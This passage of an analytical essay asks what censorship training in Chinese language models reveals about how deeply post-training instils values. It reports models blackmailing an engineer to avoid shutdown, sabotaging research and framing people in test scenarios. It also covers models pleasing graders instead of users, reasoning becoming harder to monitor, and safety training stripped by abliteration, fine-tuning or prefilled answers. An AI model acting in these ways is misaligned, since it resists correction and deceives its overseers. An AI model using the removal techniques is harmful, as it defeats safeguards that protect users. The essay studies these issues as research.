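None of this shows that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 with such a reward. The published experiment used general harmful prompts, and the report includes no measurement of the reward's effect on political answers. Customer pressure for more helpful models could have reduced refusals even without the standard, and more official text in pretraining could have increased reframing.

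Base models could help separate these causes. If later Qwen base models already give the official account more often than earlier ones, pretraining explains at least part of the rise. If only the finished models differ, post-training is the more likely cause. Researchers would need to put the same few hundred questions to every generation, in Chinese and English, and have people rate a large share of the answers. They would also need to do the same with successive models from other Chinese companies and from American ones, because a limit in Chinese law can't explain a change that appears in both countries' models. Linking the change to the 5% limit itself would require data only Alibaba has, such as its pre-release test results or the rewards it used in training.

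## What the case shows about trained values in general

Frank treats political censorship as a test case for post-training in general. If that is right, what researchers learn by examining the internals of a Chinese model should also apply to the training that teaches other models to be honest or to decline harmful requests. Whether it does depends on what the Chinese companies' training changed in their models, and the evidence fits at least three explanations.

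### A thin policy, a substantial one, or answers to a test

On Frank's account, post-training mostly teaches a model when to use what it already knows. Safety rules, corporate guidelines and content moderation would work the same way, because each attaches a trained response to a subject the model already recognises.

Much of the evidence suggests that state-mandated value training is shallow. The two Qwen3 models could state facts they usually left out, a few neutral opening words made R1 answer nearly everything it had suppressed, and ten examples were enough to make another model suppress answers to most questions about Taiwan. If safety training is equally shallow, anyone with a model's weights could easily remove it and keep the model's knowledge of how to build a weapon.

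Frank also found signs that the policy leaves a distinct trace inside the model. In Qwen3-8B, recalculating the political direction from 1,000 random resamples of the prompts gave nearly the same direction each time, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95 from the 12th layer onwards. In Phi-4-mini and GLM-4, which rarely gave official answers, the similarity was between 0.55 and 0.83. But a clear trace need not cause the behaviour, and removing the political directions changed the models' answers much less than the thin-policy account predicts.

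Frank has barely tested the theory outside politics. In one model, Frank derived a direction from eight prompts containing gender stereotypes and eight neutral ones, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Frank argues that this fits the theory, since a model without a concentrated policy on gender has nothing to remove. A change in behaviour would also have fitted the theory, so the result hardly tests it. Frank accepts that the theory needs a rigorous demonstration in a second domain.

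Lin calls R1's censorship "a substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy". As evidence that it can be edited, Lin cites groups that fine-tuned R1, edited its weights or compressed it, and reported fewer political refusals with little loss on benchmarks. Lin also stresses that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold a model's knowledge. In Lin's view there is no neutral model underneath to recover, because the pretraining text already had its own norms and omissions. Retraining R1 to discuss Tiananmen therefore produces a third set of trained values rather than uncovering an original one.

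Frank claims that training left the knowledge in place, and Lin claims that the training can't be removed. These could both be true, but the two accounts differ over what remains when someone tries to remove the political training. The evidence on refusals favours Frank, because abliteration removed almost all of them. The evidence on official answers favours Lin, because Ko's edited Qwen still described Taiwan as part of the People's Republic and Perplexity's retrained R1 generated a false past for a dissident.

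However, Lin's point about shared weights doesn't show that the component is substantial. A change to weights that also store chemistry and grammar can still be tiny and easy to reverse, as the return of refusals in Perplexity's compressed model suggests.

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they concern values. Chinese companies trained their models to pass tests, not to care about national unity, and the tests give no credit for a consistent outlook or for holding a position under argument. If a cram school's students forget everything after the exam, that is poor evidence that schools can't teach. On this account, the mandated disposition is shallow because the companies aimed for nothing deeper, so its shallowness is weak evidence of what training can achieve.

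This test-passing account explains why GLM-Z1 could be guarded in Chinese and frank in English, and why the Qwen3 models marked their own official claims as false. It is less good at explaining behaviour that no test required. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to teach R1 the official line in Farsi, and Moonshot had no obvious reason to make Kimi answer a question about Australia with a Xi Jinping slogan. Either these companies wanted to do more than pass the tests, or the training affected more behaviour than they intended.

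### From censorship to other values

Companies instil both political censorship and safety behaviour through example answers and graded responses, so a weakness in these methods should affect both. For refusals, this inference is sound but adds little, since Qi and colleagues had already shown directly how easily safety training can be undone. It matters more for values such as honesty, which researchers can't test by counting refusals. But state-mandated values differ from ordinary ones in several ways, and most of the differences make trained values look shallower than they need to be.

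The state mandate often conflicts with facts in the pretraining text. A model that describes 1989 in official terms, for example, has to contradict many accounts it has learned. Honesty and kindness conflict less with that text, because much human writing recommends them. If Ji and colleagues are right that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining, such training should erode the official account of 1989 faster than it erodes kindness.

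Researchers may also overestimate how deeply post-training instilled a disposition where the Chinese web already carries the official line, because pretraining supports that disposition too. This support could be one reason why abliteration changed Ko's Qwen more on 1989 than on Taiwan, although Qwen had also refused many more questions about 1989.

The mandate is also defined mostly by topic, so a model can do well on the test questions by recognising a subject and giving the matching answer. Developers don't have to teach it why unity matters or what unity would require in other cases. Honesty applies to every subject, so teaching it requires something more general. The mandate therefore understates how deeply developers can instil values that they teach with reasons. It is better evidence about rules such as "do not explain how to make nerve agents", which are also defined by topic.

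A company gains little from exceeding the pass mark. Once its model passes the assessment, filters can catch many of the remaining bad answers, and the company can work on making the model better at programming. This too makes value training look weaker than it could be. The bias is reduced because regulators can suspend a service over an answer that reaches the public, which gives companies some reason to aim higher. Western developers also work to finite benchmarks under commercial pressure, and they too may stop when the scores look good.

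The developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can block or monitor attempts to retrain it, edit its weights or write the start of its answers, as long as nobody steals the weights. The Chinese results, which come from open-weight models, therefore overstate the danger to a closed service in everyday use. But they do not understate how deep the training went, because keeping weights secret does not change what is in them.

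Secrecy can make a closed model's values look deeper than they are. Lin points out that outsiders can't tell which of a closed model's behaviours come from its weights and which from filters around it. If such a model expresses the same values in every test, a filter may be the reason.

Given these differences, the Chinese case can show that companies are able to ship a model with a disposition that looks settled in ordinary use but gives way under modest pressure. It doesn't establish that training can do no better, which would take an example of developers who tried to instil a value along with the reasons for it and then tested it on unfamiliar cases.

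### Training meant to go deep

Anthropic has published such an example. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

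Researchers first tried the approach closest to preparing for a Chinese assessment. They generated dilemmas very similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of dilemma, with the assistant still behaving well but also discussing its ethics and values. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

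Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice conversations were very different from the test-like dilemmas because the model itself had nothing to gain and no action to take. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

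A comparison of two released models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiments, but it is still good support for the test-passing account of the Chinese models. Anthropic wanted to instil a general value, and training on something close to the test produced a good score with limited generalisation. A company that wants only the score has even less reason to expect its training to generalise.

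Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. Their results fit this conclusion but don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. When preparing the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so better reasons may explain only part of the difference.

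They also tried teaching the constitution through documents, much as Slocum and colleagues had implanted false facts. Training a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so was a weak test. Deliberately fine-tuning the model to cause harm would be a much harder one.

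Some signs of shallowness remained. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After the constitutional training, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. These failures resemble the ones in models under the mandate. NVIDIA's Bolt changed its position on Taiwan with the script, and the smaller Qwen3 model judged the same text differently depending on whether it appeared to be its own. A refusal to blackmail that depends on the AI's name should count as less deeply held, just as a view on Taiwan does when it depends on the script.

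Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour to a gap in Anthropic's training. Most of the relevant examples were ordinary chats, so when the model had tools and a task of its own, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do, and much of that text was probably science fiction. This weakens one contrast between censorship and other values, since training a model to accept shutdown may work against its pretraining too. Human writing may favour kindness in general, but it also contains many stories of machines that resist being switched off.

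Training against a test can change behaviour beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because these methods were the most successful in a search, they show what is possible more than what is typical. The agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, which leaves less room for a trick that works on only one. China's standards could encourage similarly broad effects by testing models on questions their developers have never seen.

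More recently, Lindsey, at Anthropic, was less optimistic about deep training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models and has been investigating failures, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. People who investigate failures see training at its worst, so their impression is a poor guide to how often it fails. But the team can directly examine models trained with the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic has used in every model since Opus 4.5.

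This makes it hard to blame the shallowness of the Chinese models entirely on their developers' modest aims. Anthropic aimed much higher and trained with reasons as well as rules, yet the resulting values carry over to some distant cases and fail in others. The test-passing account is probably right that Chinese companies could have instilled a deeper disposition, but they might not have been able to instill one that passes all six tests of depth.

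### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

If the companies wanted only to pass, they still have to account for R1's answers in Farsi and Kimi's digressions. One possibility is that training spread these behaviours by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can make a trait more common when the reward does not target it. Their analysis leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is:

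change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Their covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose a company rewards a model for avoiding prohibited content. Half of its answers about other countries pass, and one round of training multiplies their probability by 1.5. The other half fail, and training multiplies theirs by 0.5. Now suppose 60% of the passing answers change the subject to China's achievements, compared with 20% of the failing ones. Before the update, the model changes the subject in 40% of its answers. Afterwards the figure is

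0.5 × 1.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

The average of w is 1 and the covariance is 0.10, so the equation gives the same increase of ten percentage points. The digression became more common because it tended to appear in answers that passed, although nobody rewarded the digression itself.

Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they observed in language models during reinforcement learning. Kimi may have learned to digress in this way, though that is only a guess. If it did, the breadth of its behaviour is not evidence that Moonshot wanted to instil a general outlook, or that Kimi has one.

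*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. This can earn reward on every task, unlike a rule about Tiananmen, which earns reward only on questions about Tiananmen.

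This complicates the advice to make training more varied. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour improved faster when they added unneeded tools and more varied instructions to some of the training tasks. But variety could strengthen either a general value or a general habit of pleasing graders, and the two may produce identical answers during training. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming task but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice the cheating.

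A model could hold to the official account of 1989 for the same kind of reason. If it expected every conversation to be graded by someone who preferred that account, it might keep to it in any language, extend it to new protests and defend it in argument. It would pass several tests of depth without any commitment to the Party's view. Its behavior would differ from a committed model's only when it came to believe its graders wanted something else.

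Evidence that reinforcement learning produces such models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version what its grader liked and what another authority, such as its users, liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that favoring the grader is not an automatic result of this kind of training.

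Researchers could run a similar experiment on a Chinese model. They could teach one copy that its graders prefer official accounts and its users prefer frank ones, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies' answers followed the graders' preferences, the mandated disposition would be partly a way of pleasing graders. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful way to check for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

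### The same methods in a censor's hands

Governments that want deeper censorship could also use methods that instil values more deeply. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Alignment methods make a model follow chosen intentions and values, whoever chooses them. A company can train a model on the preferences of annotators picked for their loyalty. It can also replace the principles in a method such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a written list.

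Since every kind of alignment suppresses some outputs, Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell its misuse from its proper use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Under these criteria, a model may refuse to give bomb-making instructions but not to discuss the killings of 1989. The second criterion covers companies as well as states. As an example, they cite Elon Musk's efforts to bring the answers of his company's model, Grok, closer to his own politics, apparently by changing its system prompt.

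They also rank the available tools by depth. Filtering the pretraining text is the most expensive and has the deepest effect, because a model can't easily produce what it never learned. Post-training costs less and its effects persist, but others can train them away or get around them. System prompts and filters are cheap, quick to change and superficial. The evidence from Chinese models mostly supports this order. It also suggests that a censor gets the most durable results by controlling what people publish online, as the Chinese state already does, because that text also ends up in foreign companies' pretraining data.

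Chinese institutions have shown some interest in teaching doctrine as well as banning topics. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily* developed for training models. They also report that in May 2024 the CAC revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on the 14 points of Xi Jinping's political philosophy. Texts that explain a doctrine resemble Anthropic's constitutional documents more than a list of forbidden questions does. A company could also copy the advice method, using conversations in which the model counsels an official torn between the Party and a friend.

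Such training might work less well for a censor. If a doctrine requires a model to deny well-documented events, the reasons given for it will conflict with much of what the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims stayed distinguishable from true ones when they contradicted basic facts. The method would probably work better for contested judgments, such as whether national unity should come before individual rights, than for factual matters, such as the death toll at Tiananmen in 1989.

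Ball and Hackemann reject the conclusion, which some people would draw, that alignment research should stop. They argue that poorly aligned models can harm vulnerable users and help criminals, and that mistakes will matter more as models act with less supervision. They also present a libertarian version of the opposing view, in which adults are entitled to the information they ask for and jailbreaks protect that freedom, much as virtual private networks let people get around internet censorship.

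The Chinese evidence gives another reason to continue this research. Ordinary fine-tuning can already make a model suppress political content, and any company that can build a chatbot can do it, so stopping research now would do little to hinder censors. The argument about jailbreaks has some merit, since Ablove and colleagues got relevant answers to every question that Chinese services had blocked. But few users will try jailbreaks, and those that get a model to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown can also get it to help with a weapon.

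Value training matters more when a government also blocks foreign models, as China does with Western ones, because people then depend on domestic models. Anyone who thinks the danger exaggerated because governments have simpler ways to censor AI therefore underrates how well the two methods work together. Ball and Hackemann argue that the protection courts and constitutions give citizens of democracies depends on governments being willing and able to enforce the law, and that in the United States the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model.

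They propose disclosure of training methods to independent auditors, benchmarks for political suppression in many countries, competition between models, and public education. They acknowledge that disclosure rules can't do much where the state is the censor. Benchmarks that don't need a developer's help are more promising, if they measure reframing as well as refusal.

The thin-policy account is consistent with the dual-use argument because a censor needs less depth than a safety team does. Training as shallow as R1's can serve a censor well even if anyone can strip it out. To shape what most people read about 1989, a model only has to give the official account to users who ask plain questions and don't modify its weights. The same training can be inadequate for safety, because a company that wants to keep its model from helping to build a weapon has to stop the rare user who will try every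 jailbreak, and a company whose model works unsupervised needs the model's values to hold in situations that nobody foresaw.
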